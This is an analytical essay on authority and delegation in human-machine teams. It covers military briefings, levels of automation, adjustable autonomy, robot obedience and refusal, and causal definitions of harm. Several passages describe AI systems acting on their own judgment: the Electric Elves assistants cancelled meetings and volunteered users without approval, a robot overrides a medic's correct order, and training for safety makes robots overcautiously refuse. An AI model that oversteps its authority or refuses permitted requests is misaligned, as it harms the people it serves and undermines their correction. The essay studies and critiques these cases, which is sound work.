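Military commanders face the same problem with human subordinates. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at US Army research organizations, describe two briefings that commanders use to check that subordinates understand a task before using their authority to perform it. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they plan to carry out the mission and manage the risks. Rules of engagement, which military lawyers review, then limit what the subordinates may do.

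Military practices for delegating authority, such as back briefings, don't always work. Madison and colleagues cite the 2015 US airstrike that killed 42 people at a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. US forces failed to positively identify the target and didn't follow the rules correctly. Madison and colleagues also expect AI to change these practices, and it isn't obvious what a machine's back briefing would have to contain before a commander could rely on it.

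They connect the briefings to "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate over autonomous weapons. Its two premises are that it is broadly unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and equally so for a human to simply press a button when a computer says to, without understanding the situation. In Flemisch's scheme, such a person has authority without ability. Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues later extended the scheme to this standard in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, adding autonomy and accountability.

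Descriptions of delegated authority can be misleading. On December 15, 2020, the US Air Force flew a U-2 reconnaissance aircraft with an AI system called ARTUµ on board, its first military flight with an AI copilot. ARTUµ controlled the sensor and navigation systems, while a human pilot flew the plane. Konaev, in *We Don't Serve Their Kind Here*, describes ARTUµ as the "mission commander" with final decision authority on the team, which sounds like command of the aircraft.

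Both descriptions can be true because "final" applies only to certain decisions. A system can have final authority over where a sensor points but none over whether the aircraft turns for home. On the 1978 scale, it would be at a high level for the first function and the lowest level for the second. Even narrow authority can affect the pilot's safety, because a sensor aimed at a ground target may not be scanning for threats to the aircraft.

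### What higher levels cost

People who supervise automation often fall "out of the loop", meaning that they lose track of the situation and then notice a problem late or can't take over well. Mica Endsley and others have studied this for decades. The National Academies report gives three causes: people are poor at sustained monitoring and may trust the machine too much, they get poor feedback from it, and they become less engaged when they aren't doing the task themselves.

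The "lumberjack effect" is that more automation improves performance when everything works but worsens it when something fails. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable the automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to know what she needs to know when it fails. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation, but the committee says the improvement generally isn't enough to overcome the problem. The committee expects the greatest difficulty with AI that performs an entire function, from gathering data to acting.

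Making the machine's reasoning visible also has limits, because an explanation on a display helps only if somebody looks at it, and the usual reason for automating a task is to let people attend to something else.

This means that ability, as a term in the inequality, can change over time. A pilot may be fully able to take over on the day the automation arrives and much less able two years later, while her authority and responsibility stay the same. Tsamados and colleagues describe a cycle in which people's skills fade, they become complacent, their interventions fail, and organizations respond by automating more.

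The target-spotting experiment in *Teammates Instead of Tools* shows the benefits and drawbacks in more detail. Its four agents were simulated drones, and each participant completed four five-minute missions with them, one at each level, in varying order. The drones photographed soldiers, and the participant and drone had to classify them as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end, the participant chose a route without enemies for a convoy. The drones detected targets in every condition, so only the way targets were classified changed. At the two levels below consent and veto, the participant chose every label, alone in the manual condition and with a suggestion from the drone in the advice condition.

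The researchers matched the veto condition, despite its name, to level 7 because the drone's label took effect at once. A true veto, at level 6, comes before the action. Correcting a label afterward is easy, but the same arrangement would be useless for a missile.

The drones were about 92% reliable. On each mission they missed two targets, and they also mislabeled two in every condition except the manual one. Forty-one people remained in the analysis.

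| Measure | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets identified correctly | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Workload score | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Stress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Rated effectiveness (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Participants who chose a wrong route | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Consent and veto were significantly better than manual and advice on identification, workload and stress, and didn't differ significantly from each other. But in the veto condition, participants left the most labeling errors uncorrected and found the fewest targets that the drones had missed.

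The identification score makes the veto condition look better than it was. The drones found 24 of 26 targets and labeled 22 of those correctly. If the score covers all 26, a participant who did nothing would have scored about 85%, and the actual average of 88.5% is equivalent to correcting about one of the drones' four errors.

This is fairly good evidence that asking for consent can relieve people without removing them from the decision, at least for a task like this one. The evidence is weaker on other points, such as wrong routes, which so few people chose that the differences in that row may be due to chance. The level had no significant effect on trust, but the researchers had excluded six people whose trust scores or numbers of manual photographs were far from average, who are the people most likely to have reacted strongly. The missions were also too short to show whether skills fade.

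### Pilots as parents

*The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots about autonomous teammates. The pilots saw themselves in a parental role toward a machine that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behavior and might not lose trust in it if it did something unethical. Once they felt it had matured, the same conduct would probably lower their trust. They would then want to understand how it had reached its decision, though they doubted they could, and would expect it to indicate that it was improving.

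Flemisch and his colleagues also give the example of a parent leading a small child across a busy road. The parent decides when to cross and carries all the responsibility, because the child has little ability. This division is consistent because the parent can pick the child up and run. A pilot could have the same responsibility for an immature machine wingman but lack the parent's control, because the machine can be faster than the pilot and engineers the pilot has never met may control what it learns.

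The interviews concern subjective responsibility, the scheme's term for the responsibility a person feels. Objective responsibility is what others will hold him to, and a court or an accident board might divide it quite differently. Fourteen interviews can't establish how common the attitude is, even among pilots, but they suggest that a pilot who excuses bad behavior because the machine is immature may keep flying with it when he ought to ask for its authority to be reduced. Nobody has said how he would tell when the machine has matured.

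### Ultimate authority and adaptive allocation

Most military researchers hold that the human must keep ultimate authority. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, describe humans and software agents that share decisions, with the human as the senior partner. The human has what they call a privileged loop, which lets her change how the agent weighs its goals or replace its plan. If a ground robot is running late on its way to watch a bridge, for example, she can give timeliness more weight and have the agent plan again, or she can send a drone herself.

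Konaev offers a different reason for the rule, arguing from science fiction that people trust intelligent machines only while the people remain in control of the relationship. Science fiction is weak evidence about real teams, and she acknowledges research showing that people often trust such systems readily, even when they can't follow the systems' reasoning.

Barnes and colleagues also allow an agent to take the initiative without waiting for permission when workload is high, and to return it afterward. For example, the agent might shoot down an incoming missile once a deadline has passed. The human then exercises ultimate authority by setting the rule beforehand and changing it later, while the machine decides in the moment. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and responsibility in human–machine systems*, go further and argue that whether the human should have final authority depends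 on the context. They examine cases in which the machine initiates the transfer of authority.

The National Academies committee distinguishes adaptive automation, where the system changes the level of automation, from adaptable automation, where the human does. The few studies that compare them generally favor adaptable automation on workload, performance and preference, and people can prepare for a change they make themselves. The strongest argument for adaptive automation is that a person may be too busy to change the level just when she most needs help.

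Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, propose that allocation should follow how far teammates trust one another at the moment. Their trust has three parts:

1. Capability: whether a teammate can perform the function now, given its location and whether it is busy.
2. Predictability: how likely it is to succeed.
3. Integrity: whether it puts team goals ahead of its own and stays within the mission's moral, legal and ethical limits.

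Each teammate moves up or down the ladder as its scores change. If the others don't trust the most capable member enough to perform a function, the team may then choose the next most suitable one.

One example uses four software agents in a simulated maze. Some patches of floor are tokens for an agent with the collector role but traps for others, who then need a teammate to release them. An agent that detours to gather tokens may be serving its own goal while the team is trying to get out quickly. For each function, an agent scores 3 if it can manage alone, 2 if it is less than fully reliable, 1 if it needs support and 0 if it can't do it. The collector and a "neutral" agent both total 9, but the neutral agent scores 3 for helping teammates and 0 for gathering tokens, while the collector scores 1 for helping and 3 for gathering. That difference matters to a trapped agent, so the total is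 a poor basis for assigning authority.

The ladder improves on a fixed level because it can withdraw authority when ability drops, as the inequality requires. Its treatment of integrity also goes beyond Flemisch's scheme, which would accept a very able machine with the wrong goal. But the maze has no human participants, and the researchers based the role scores on their own assumptions. Baber and colleagues also want the collective to share accountability for a failed mission. That may reflect how such failures happen, but it doesn't identify who had the power to prevent a teammate's injury.

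Whichever partner changes the allocation, the other has to know in time. In HAVEit, transfers were "interlocked", meaning that the car gave up control only when it had clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as hands on the wheel together with force on the wheel or a pedal. If the driver didn't respond to escalating alarms, the car brought itself to a safe stop and waited. A robot holding a beam over the medic can't wait indefinitely for its partner to take over, and putting the beam down may be the most dangerous thing it could do.

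## When a machine should act without asking

A machine that has permission to act still has to decide, case by case, whether to go ahead, ask its human partner, wait until it knows more, or refuse. Research on adjustable autonomy concerns machines that vary their own independence, usually by passing a decision to a person and sometimes by taking it back. One of the best-documented cases involves office meetings, where the stakes were low enough for researchers to let the software make real mistakes.

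### What the Electric Elves got wrong

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes the Electric Elves, a team of software assistants. Ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California used them heavily from June to December 2000. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings when its user was running late, volunteered the user for research presentations and ordered lunch.

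Friday often couldn't predict whether its user would make it to a meeting on time. The user could usually tell, but asking her interrupted her work, and she might not answer. Meanwhile, the other attendees might already be waiting.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. It recorded a dozen facts about each situation, then asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions by itself in future. It built two decision trees, which are learned sets of if-then rules, from the answers. One tree chose the action and the other chose who would decide. When the second tree picked the user, Friday asked her and waited indefinitely for an answer, which kept her colleagues waiting too.

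The researchers then added a time limit. If the user didn't answer within five minutes, Friday acted alone. This helped at first, but several things went wrong once the system was running around the clock:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalized too far from its training examples.
- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
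- One Friday postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give, again after a time-out.

The time limit made Friday act in the cases where it had learned to leave the decision to the user. Her silence meant she was busy or away, which had no bearing on whether cancelling the meeting was a good idea. Each of the 50 postponements, by contrast, correctly followed a learned rule, but the rule didn't account for the nuisance to everyone else, and Friday didn't plan far enough ahead to replace them with one long delay.

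### Planning more than one handover

Scerri and colleagues blamed the "one-shot" choice between acting and asking, and replaced it with a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence of handovers that the agent plans in advance. In their notation, H means the human has the decision and A means the agent has it. The five-minute rule is H(5)A. D stands for a change to the team's arrangements, such as postponing the meeting, which allows more time but has drawbacks. Under HDHA, the agent asks the user, postpones the meeting if it gets no answer, gives the user more time, and finally decides for itself.

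The agent compares strategies by their expected utility:

EU = ∫ P(t) · [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt, from t = 0 to infinity

- **EU** is the average value to the team of following the strategy.
- **P(t)** describes how likely it is that whoever has the decision will make it at time t. Users took about five minutes on average to answer a message on their workstation, and about an hour to answer one on a handheld device.
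- **EQ(t)** is the expected quality of that decision, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A likely mistake lowers it, and a costly one lowers it further.
- **W(t)** is what it costs the team to have gone without a decision until time t. It rises until some deadline, after which waiting can do no more damage.

The integral weights the value of a decision at each moment by the chance that the decision comes then, and adds up the results. When control passes from the user to the agent, P and EQ change to the agent's values.

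If the agent postpones at time s by an amount d, the cost of waiting until a later time t becomes W(s) + W(t − d) − W(s − d), plus the cost of the postponement itself. The team has already incurred W(s), and after s the waiting cost grows as slowly as it did at a time d earlier.

Scerri and colleagues calculated the expected utility of four strategies for different meetings:

| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act | Ask, postpone, then act |
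|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large meeting, user away from department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so the ranking of the strategies is more believable than the size of the losses. Asking and then acting is a good strategy when the user is nearby. But when the user is away and the meeting is large, it is no better than acting alone, and postponing makes things worse.

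The new Fridays chose their strategies with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a series of actions when the results are uncertain. They could also wait, without asking or deciding, because users know better whether they'll be on time as a meeting gets closer. The designers prohibited a fourth postponement. Users could add their own prohibitions, and some forbade Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime or acting alone in certain situations.

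The system monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. For most users, Friday made at least half of the postponements by itself. Scerri and colleagues report that none of the four failures happened again, and that most later mistakes involved asking a few minutes too early. This is encouraging, though the designers were among the users and didn't run a controlled comparison. Some users also adapted to the software by coming to meetings a minute or two early, in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting.

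### What it is worth to ask

A simpler calculation shows what decides between acting and asking. Suppose the rescue robot is considering whether to lift the beam off the medic. Lifting is the right choice with probability 0.9. It gains 10 if it's right and loses 50 if it's wrong, and leaving the beam alone is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth:

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

If the robot asks the medic and she always answers correctly, it lifts only when it should. The expected value of asking is then 0.9 × 10 = 9, minus the harm done by the delay. Asking is therefore better than lifting right away as long as that harm is less than 5, the expected loss that her answer prevents (0.1 × 50). No other information can be worth more than 5 to the robot either. If a second scan of the rubble would settle whether to lift with less delay than asking, the robot should scan again.

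**If the medic is slow**, the robot must decide what to do when she doesn't answer. Suppose she has a 40% chance of answering in time. If the robot asks, then lifts the beam anyway when it hears nothing, the plan is worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 4 = 6, minus the loss from the delay. Acting at once is worth 4, so asking first is better only if the delay loses less than 2. If the robot instead leaves the beam alone when she doesn't answer, the plan is worth only 3.6 before subtracting the loss from the delay.

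If the loss from a wrong lift rises to 150, lifting without an answer is worth −6. Asking and then lifting after silence is worth 0, while asking and then leaving the beam alone after silence is still worth 3.6. With these odds, the two defaults are equally good at a loss of 90. Whether a machine should treat silence as permission therefore depends on how large the loss from a mistake would be. The five-minute rule in the Electric Elves used the same default for trivial and serious decisions.

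The right time limit also depends on how quickly people answer. With the original numbers, the medic's answer improves on the robot's own decision by 5. If she takes five minutes on average and is equally likely to answer at any moment, each minute of waiting brings about 1 unit of benefit. The robot should take the decision back once another minute of delay would do more harm than that. If she takes an hour on average, each minute brings only about 0.08, so the robot should take it back much sooner. If every minute of delay does the same harm, the comparison never changes, and the robot should either wait indefinitely or not ask at all. Scerri and colleagues derive a similar result in general form.

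Asking is worth less if the medic makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly forbids 10% of good lifts and wrongly approves 10% of bad ones. Asking is then worth 7.6, before accounting for the delay. If she's wrong more than about 36% of the time, the robot does better without her. A partner who approves everything doesn't help, because the robot takes the same action it would have taken anyway, only later.

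The robot's decision depends on its estimate of its chance of success. If the true probability is 0.8 but the robot estimates 0.9, it will lift the beam when it should leave it alone, because acting at once is then worth −2.

Scerri and colleagues varied the penalty in their model for keeping colleagues waiting, and found that Friday asked most often when the penalty was moderate. When it was low, Friday's own decisions were good enough. When it was high, waiting for a reply was too risky, so Friday acted alone even though its judgment was poor. This policy is sensible on average, but a person in an emergency may get the machine's least reliable decisions without anyone checking them.

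### When the human gives the wrong order

Friday's designers assumed that users who answered would answer correctly. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its model, a human gives the robot an order at each step, and the robot chooses whether to follow it. Both have the same goal, but only the human knows exactly what she values. She is "noisily rational", meaning she usually gives good orders but sometimes gives bad ones. The robot treats her orders as evidence about her preferences, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning.

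The model has two main measures. Obedience is the probability that the robot follows the order. The autonomy advantage is how much better the robot does, on average, than it would by following the order:

Δ = E[R(robot's action) − R(human's order)]

The reward, R, measures how well an action serves the human's real preferences. When the robot obeys, the difference in reward between its action and the human's order is zero, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and that it obeys blindly only if the human is perfectly rational. As the robot learns her preferences, it ends up following only her best orders. The worse her orders are, the more the robot can eventually gain, but the more slowly it learns from them.

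The rescue robot can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose the medic, who is wrong 10% of the time, tells it not to lift. It had put the chance that lifting was right at 90%. Bayes' rule combines this estimate with her order:

(0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

Lifting is now worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20, so the robot should obey. It should override her only if she's wrong more than about 36% of the time, which is also when asking her stops being useful.

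Suppose the robot starts out 99% sure, for no good reason. After her order it still puts the chance at about 92%, calculates that lifting is worth 5, and overrides her. If 90% was the right starting figure, lifting is actually worth −20. The robot's reasoning is valid, but its model is wrong, and it has overruled the person who could have corrected it.

Milli and colleagues are most concerned about robots that don't know everything the human cares about. Suppose the robot rates lifts only by speed and steadiness, and can choose among three: slow and shaky, middling on both, or fast and steady. The medic orders the middling one. That lift isn't the best under any weighting of speed and steadiness, so the robot will never carry out her order. But she may have chosen it because it raises less dust, which the robot doesn't take into account.

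A robot with this kind of gap in its list of features obeys less than it should, and it may do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot that instead considers extra, irrelevant features is safer, since it becomes more obedient and still outperforms a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to notice a gap. If it always adopts the preferences that make the human's orders most likely, it should nearly always agree with her first order. If it disagrees, its list is probably incomplete, and it should obey.

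They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. The argument for obedience is probably stronger than their mathematics can show. Their main results compare average rewards and assume that a decision on one step never affects the next, so they leave out mistakes that end the task, such as dropping a beam on the medic.

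### Delegates for cases that look alike

People also have to decide when to let the machine act. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI agent that makes decisions without human review. The human delegates a decision when she expects the agent to do better than she would. But she can't see everything that affects its performance, so she has to make the same choice for all the cases that look alike to her. The paper calls such a group of cases a category. The agent has its own categories because it can't see everything either.

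Suppose the robot picks a safe grip 99% of the time in dry rubble and 60% of the time in wet rubble, while the medic picks one 85% of the time in both. Ideally the robot would handle the dry rubble and the medic the wet. But she can't tell wet rubble from dry from where she is. If 80% of the rubble is dry, the robot's average is about 91%, so she lets it handle everything, including the wet rubble where she would do better. If only half is dry, its average drops to about 80%, so she never uses it.

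Designers should build the agent for the tasks people will delegate to it. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent that people use for vacations but never for business trips, where the right choice depends on the company's travel rules. The designer should stop optimizing for business trips, even if this makes the agent worse overall, because only its performance on vacations matters to the team. Greenwood and colleagues prove that there's no limit to how much better the best delegate can be, as a teammate, than the agent that performs best by itself.

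Designing the best agent to delegate to is hard because once the agent improves on some categories, people may start using it for different ones, which changes the best design again. Greenwood and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Efficient methods exist for some simpler cases, such as when the human or the machine observes only a few features. In simulations, a designer who kept updating the agent according to where people used it often got good results, but not always the best ones.

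The model optimistically assumes that people know how well the agent performs on average in each category. Under the model, designers also benefit from neglecting cases in which they expect nobody to use the agent. But people might use it in those cases anyway. For example, someone in a hurry might use a booking agent for a business trip even though it handles such trips badly, and be harmed as a result.

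### Acting without approval, then making amends

A machine that acts when it should have asked may also lose its partner's trust. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Kroon (2025) tested whether giving up some authority would help restore that trust. Thirty participants each led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two software agents, one that roamed freely and one that the participant controlled directly. About a third of the way through, the agents started acting without the participant's approval.

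One group of participants then received a promise that the agent would do better. The other group received the same promise, but the agent also reduced its own authority by lowering its level of automation and offering to let the participant restrict its cooperation with the other agent. Kroon measured trust at three points and found no significant difference between the two strategies.

The experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, so it doesn't show that the two strategies work equally well. Because every participant got at least a promise, it's also hard to tell how much trust would have recovered without any repair. Comments suggested that the agents' communication and understanding of the task didn't match what participants expected.

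Even if the two strategies restore trust equally well, they aren't equally safe. An agent that only promises to improve can still do everything it could do before. Reducing an agent's authority gives it fewer chances to repeat the mistake, regardless of how its partner feels about it.

### Refusing an order

Lyons and colleagues treat refusal as a sign of agency. They cite a 2009 book by the roboticist Ronald Arkin for the finding that most survey respondents thought autonomous robots should be able to refuse orders that violate some rules of engagement. Moshkina and Arkin's original report, *Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, shows that the survey asked whether a robot may refuse an *unethical* order from a human commander, which is a slightly different question. The two overlap, but an order can comply with the rules of engagement and still seem unethical. A robot that refuses on ethical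 grounds may therefore need more judgment than one that checks orders against written rules.

Of the 430 people whose answers Moshkina and Arkin used, 59% agreed that a robot could refuse and 25% disagreed, most of them strongly. Support was highest among the general public, at 66%, and lowest among people with policymaking experience, at 49%. These figures are a weak guide to public opinion because the survey closed in October 2007, participants chose to take part, and more than half of them had done robotics research. The researchers also wrote to 268 state legislators, but only 13 responded.

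Moshkina and Arkin take the result to mean that people care more about a robot behaving ethically than about it staying under human control. That goes further than the question did, because someone can want a robot to refuse an order to fire without wanting it to choose a different target. The same respondents were wary of autonomous robots in general. On average across six military roles, 51% accepted them, compared with 85% for human soldiers.

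In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) study how a robot should refuse a command. They built a simulated environment in which a robot receives commands of uncertain risk. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative, or refuse in one of four ways: plainly, with a neutral explanation, with empathy, or by offering a safer option. Each request for clarification halves the spread of the error in the robot's risk estimate but carries a small penalty.

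The simulated human's reactions were based on ratings that real people gave to short scenarios. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to carry a crate stacked above its rated capacity. The robot might lift it anyway, say it is worried that someone could get hurt, or explain that it can't lift the crate safely but can bring a dolly. People rated refusals that offered an alternative as the most trustworthy.

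In the simulation, unsafe compliance disappeared when Kuzmenko and Shvai blocked the robot from complying with high-risk commands. Explaining a refusal helped sustain trust. But the simulation calculates trust with a formula that was fitted to the earlier ratings and includes a term for explanations, so the trust result partly repeats a finding from those ratings.

They also found that training methods designed for safety made robots more likely to be too cautious. Refusing can also do harm. Suppose the medic, who is right 90% of the time, orders the robot to lift the beam. Her order raises the chance that lifting is right from 90% to almost 99%, and the lift is now worth about 9. If the robot refuses out of caution, that value is lost and she stays under the beam.

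## What counts as harming a partner

To decide whether to lift the beam, the rescue robot needs a number for how bad a wrong lift would be. A figure such as 50 units is convenient, but it doesn't specify what the medic would lose. The robot also can't follow the instruction "do not harm your partner" until somebody defines harm.

Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Salge and Polani (2017), in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, argue that robots can't use such a rule because they have no reliable way to connect the word "harm" with what their sensors detect, and because even people who understand the word go to court over what it covers. Language models have since weakened the objection about connecting the word to sensor data, but not the objection that people disagree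 about what counts as harm.

Switching a robot off can also hurt someone if the robot is doing something vital, as Salge and Polani point out. If the robot is holding a beam above the medic, for example, switching it off could hurt the medic.

Philosophers haven't settled on a definition of harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) quote Ben Bradley, who calls harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wants to replace it with better-behaved notions. The proposal for Europe's AI Act still refers to "harm" or "harmful" more than 25 times, by Beckers and colleagues' count.

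### Four kinds of partner harm

Partner harm is an outcome that leaves a teammate worse off than a stated baseline because of what the other partner did or failed to do. In the collapsed building it could take at least four forms:

- **Bodily injury:** the robot drops the beam on the medic. The equivalent for a machine is physical damage, such as the medic backing a vehicle over the drone.
- **Damage to the partner's task:** the robot crushes the medical kit. The medic is unhurt but can't treat her patient. She can do the same to the drone by giving it the wrong area to search.
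- **Loss of the ability to act:** the robot parks across the only way out. It hasn't broken anything, but she can do less than before.
- **Failure to help:** the robot could free her and doesn't.

One event can involve several of these kinds of harm, since a broken leg is an injury and also stops her from walking. But a safeguard against one kind may not prevent another. A limit on the force of the robot's arm would prevent some injuries but wouldn't keep the robot from blocking an exit. A rule that makes the robot stop whenever it is unsure would prevent injuries but also cause it to fail to help. None of the four requires bad intentions, so a machine that its partner perceives as benevolent can still cause any of them.

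### Comparing the outcome with a default

The most widely accepted philosophical account compares how a person fares with how she would have fared otherwise. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned that comparison into a formula. They measure how much better off she would have been if the agent had taken a chosen default action:

h(a, x, y) = ∫ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)} dy*

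- **a** is the action the agent took, and **ā** is the default action.
- **x** is the situation, and **y** is what actually happened.
- **y\*** is an outcome that might have followed the default action instead. **P** is its probability, given everything that did happen.
- **U** is how good an outcome is by the person's own preferences.

The "max" turns negative differences into zero, so cases where the action helped can't cancel cases where it hurt. A matching formula adds up the benefits. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's average utility minus the default's.

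Richens and colleagues illustrate this with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover by themselves. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it. Their model gives these results, with recovery worth 1 and death worth 0:

| | No treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
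| Patients who recover | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected benefit | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected harm | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

An algorithm that considers only recovery rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. But treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered without treatment, and treatment 1 does not. These patients make up 10% of all those given treatment 2, because 20% are allergic to it and half of those would have survived untreated.

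That last step assumes the allergy is unrelated to a patient's chances of recovering without treatment. The expected harm would be 0 if only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, and 0.2 if only patients who would have recovered without treatment had it. The recovery rates would be the same in all three cases, and no trial can observe one patient both treated and untreated, so the formula needs a causal model as well as data. Richens and colleagues mostly assume the model is known, and offer upper bounds on the harm for when it isn't.

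To make a machine avoid harm, they subtract a penalty from its utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ measures the machine's aversion to harm. In one example, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice, who expects a highly uncertain return of about $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that is certain to add $10. An assistant that maximizes the average return multiplies the investment by 20. An assistant that penalizes variance never makes the trade, whatever penalty its designers set, and shrinks or cancels the investment instead. It treats losses that the market would have caused anyway as if it had caused them.

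A harm-averse assistant makes the trade only if λ is above about 12. Below that, it also multiplies Alice's investment by 20, so calling a machine "harm-averse" means little without giving the value of λ.

Avoiding harm can require little loss of performance. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a dosing model for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. Compared with the most effective dose, a lower one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. They also prove that, under mild assumptions, any objective based on outcomes alone will favor needlessly harmful actions after some change in conditions, even if the designers retrain the machine. They don't prove that such a change is likely.

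### When another threat was waiting

The basic formula uses a version of the but-for test, under which an action caused the damage if the damage would not have happened without it. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) describes this as perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort cases (civil claims over wrongs such as injuries). The test can fail in cases of preemption, where one cause acts just before another that would have had the same effect.

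Beckers and colleagues use the example of Batman, who dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits him. He would have died without the heart attack, so by the but-for test it did him no harm. Their own definition gives a different answer. An action harms a person if it meets two conditions:

1. Her outcome has a utility below a default level, d.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

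To judge whether an event caused an outcome, we can imagine the event away while holding some other facts fixed as they actually were. Batman had already died of a heart attack, so the cannonball did not kill him. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives. The heart attack therefore harmed him, as long as being alive is the default.

Beckers and colleagues apply the same idea to a military drone that bombs a camp of refugees moments before rebels would have killed them all. The drone still harmed the refugees. Human-machine teams often work in dangerous places, so under a plain but-for test a manufacturer could excuse many injuries by pointing to the existing danger.

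Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict on preemption with a more general version of their formula, which counts only some of the routes by which an action affects a person. If Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have, they leave out the effect of Alice's theft on Eve. Beckers and colleagues object that this lets whoever builds the model pick routes that produce the answer they want. Richens and colleagues consider picking the routes part of stating the question, because an action's direct harm differs from its overall harm.

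They also give a counterexample to the causal definition. A soldier is drowning in a river, and his officer, who has a duty to help if he can, decides not to swim out. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The second sharpshooter shoots, and the soldier dies. Under the causal definition, the officer harmed the soldier. The definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire. If the officer had attempted the rescue, the second wouldn't have fired either, and the rescue would have worked.

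This is a serious problem for judging rescue robots, because the causal definition would count a robot as harming people it had no chance of saving. One might still blame the officer for not trying if he didn't know about the sharpshooters, but he didn't make the soldier worse off. The plain counterfactual formula gets this case right and Batman's wrong, while the causal definition does the reverse.

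The causal definition is also hard to apply quickly. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, though they expect practical models to be small. Richens and colleagues doubt they will be, because even their simple model of drug doses has a continuous range of actions and outcomes.

### Who chooses the default

Both definitions need a default, and neither includes a rule for choosing it. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a diner who leaves no tip. He harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but withholding the same amount in a country where nobody expects a tip merely fails to benefit the waiter.

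The default also determines when a failure to help counts as harm. Suppose a doctor does not give treatment 1, which the guidelines require, and the patient dies. Richens and colleagues would use treatment 1 as the default here. With their figures, the harm is 0.6, because the treatment would have cured 60% of the patients who die without it. If a bystander with no duty of care leaves the same patient untreated, the default is to do nothing, and the harm is 0.

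A team can settle some of these questions in advance by assigning roles. If the robot's job includes freeing trapped teammates, leaving the medic under the beam departs from its default. This is less clear if its job is to carry supplies.

The choice can reverse what a harm-averse robot does. With the same odds as before (a 0.9 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.1 chance of losing 50), lifting the beam is worth 4 on average and leaving it is worth 0. The expected harm of each action depends on the default:

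| Default | Expected harm of lifting | Expected harm of leaving the beam |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the beam | 0.1 × 50 = 5 | 0 |
| Lift the beam | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 |

With a harm aversion of 1, the robot's choice depends on the default. If the default is to leave the beam, lifting it scores 4 − 5 = −1 and leaving it scores 0, so the robot leaves the medic where she is. If the default is to lift the beam, lifting it scores 4 and leaving it scores −9, so the robot lifts it. A designer who made "do nothing" the default because it sounded safe would have made the robot too reluctant to rescue the medic.

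Beckers and colleagues think a default level of utility works better than a default action. They describe a doctor who prescribes the usual medication to a patient who has a rare and terrible reaction to it. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, although the doctor clearly harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues answer that a default is only a baseline for comparison, and that the sensible baseline for this question is no treatment. That seems right, but it means someone has to choose a baseline for each question.

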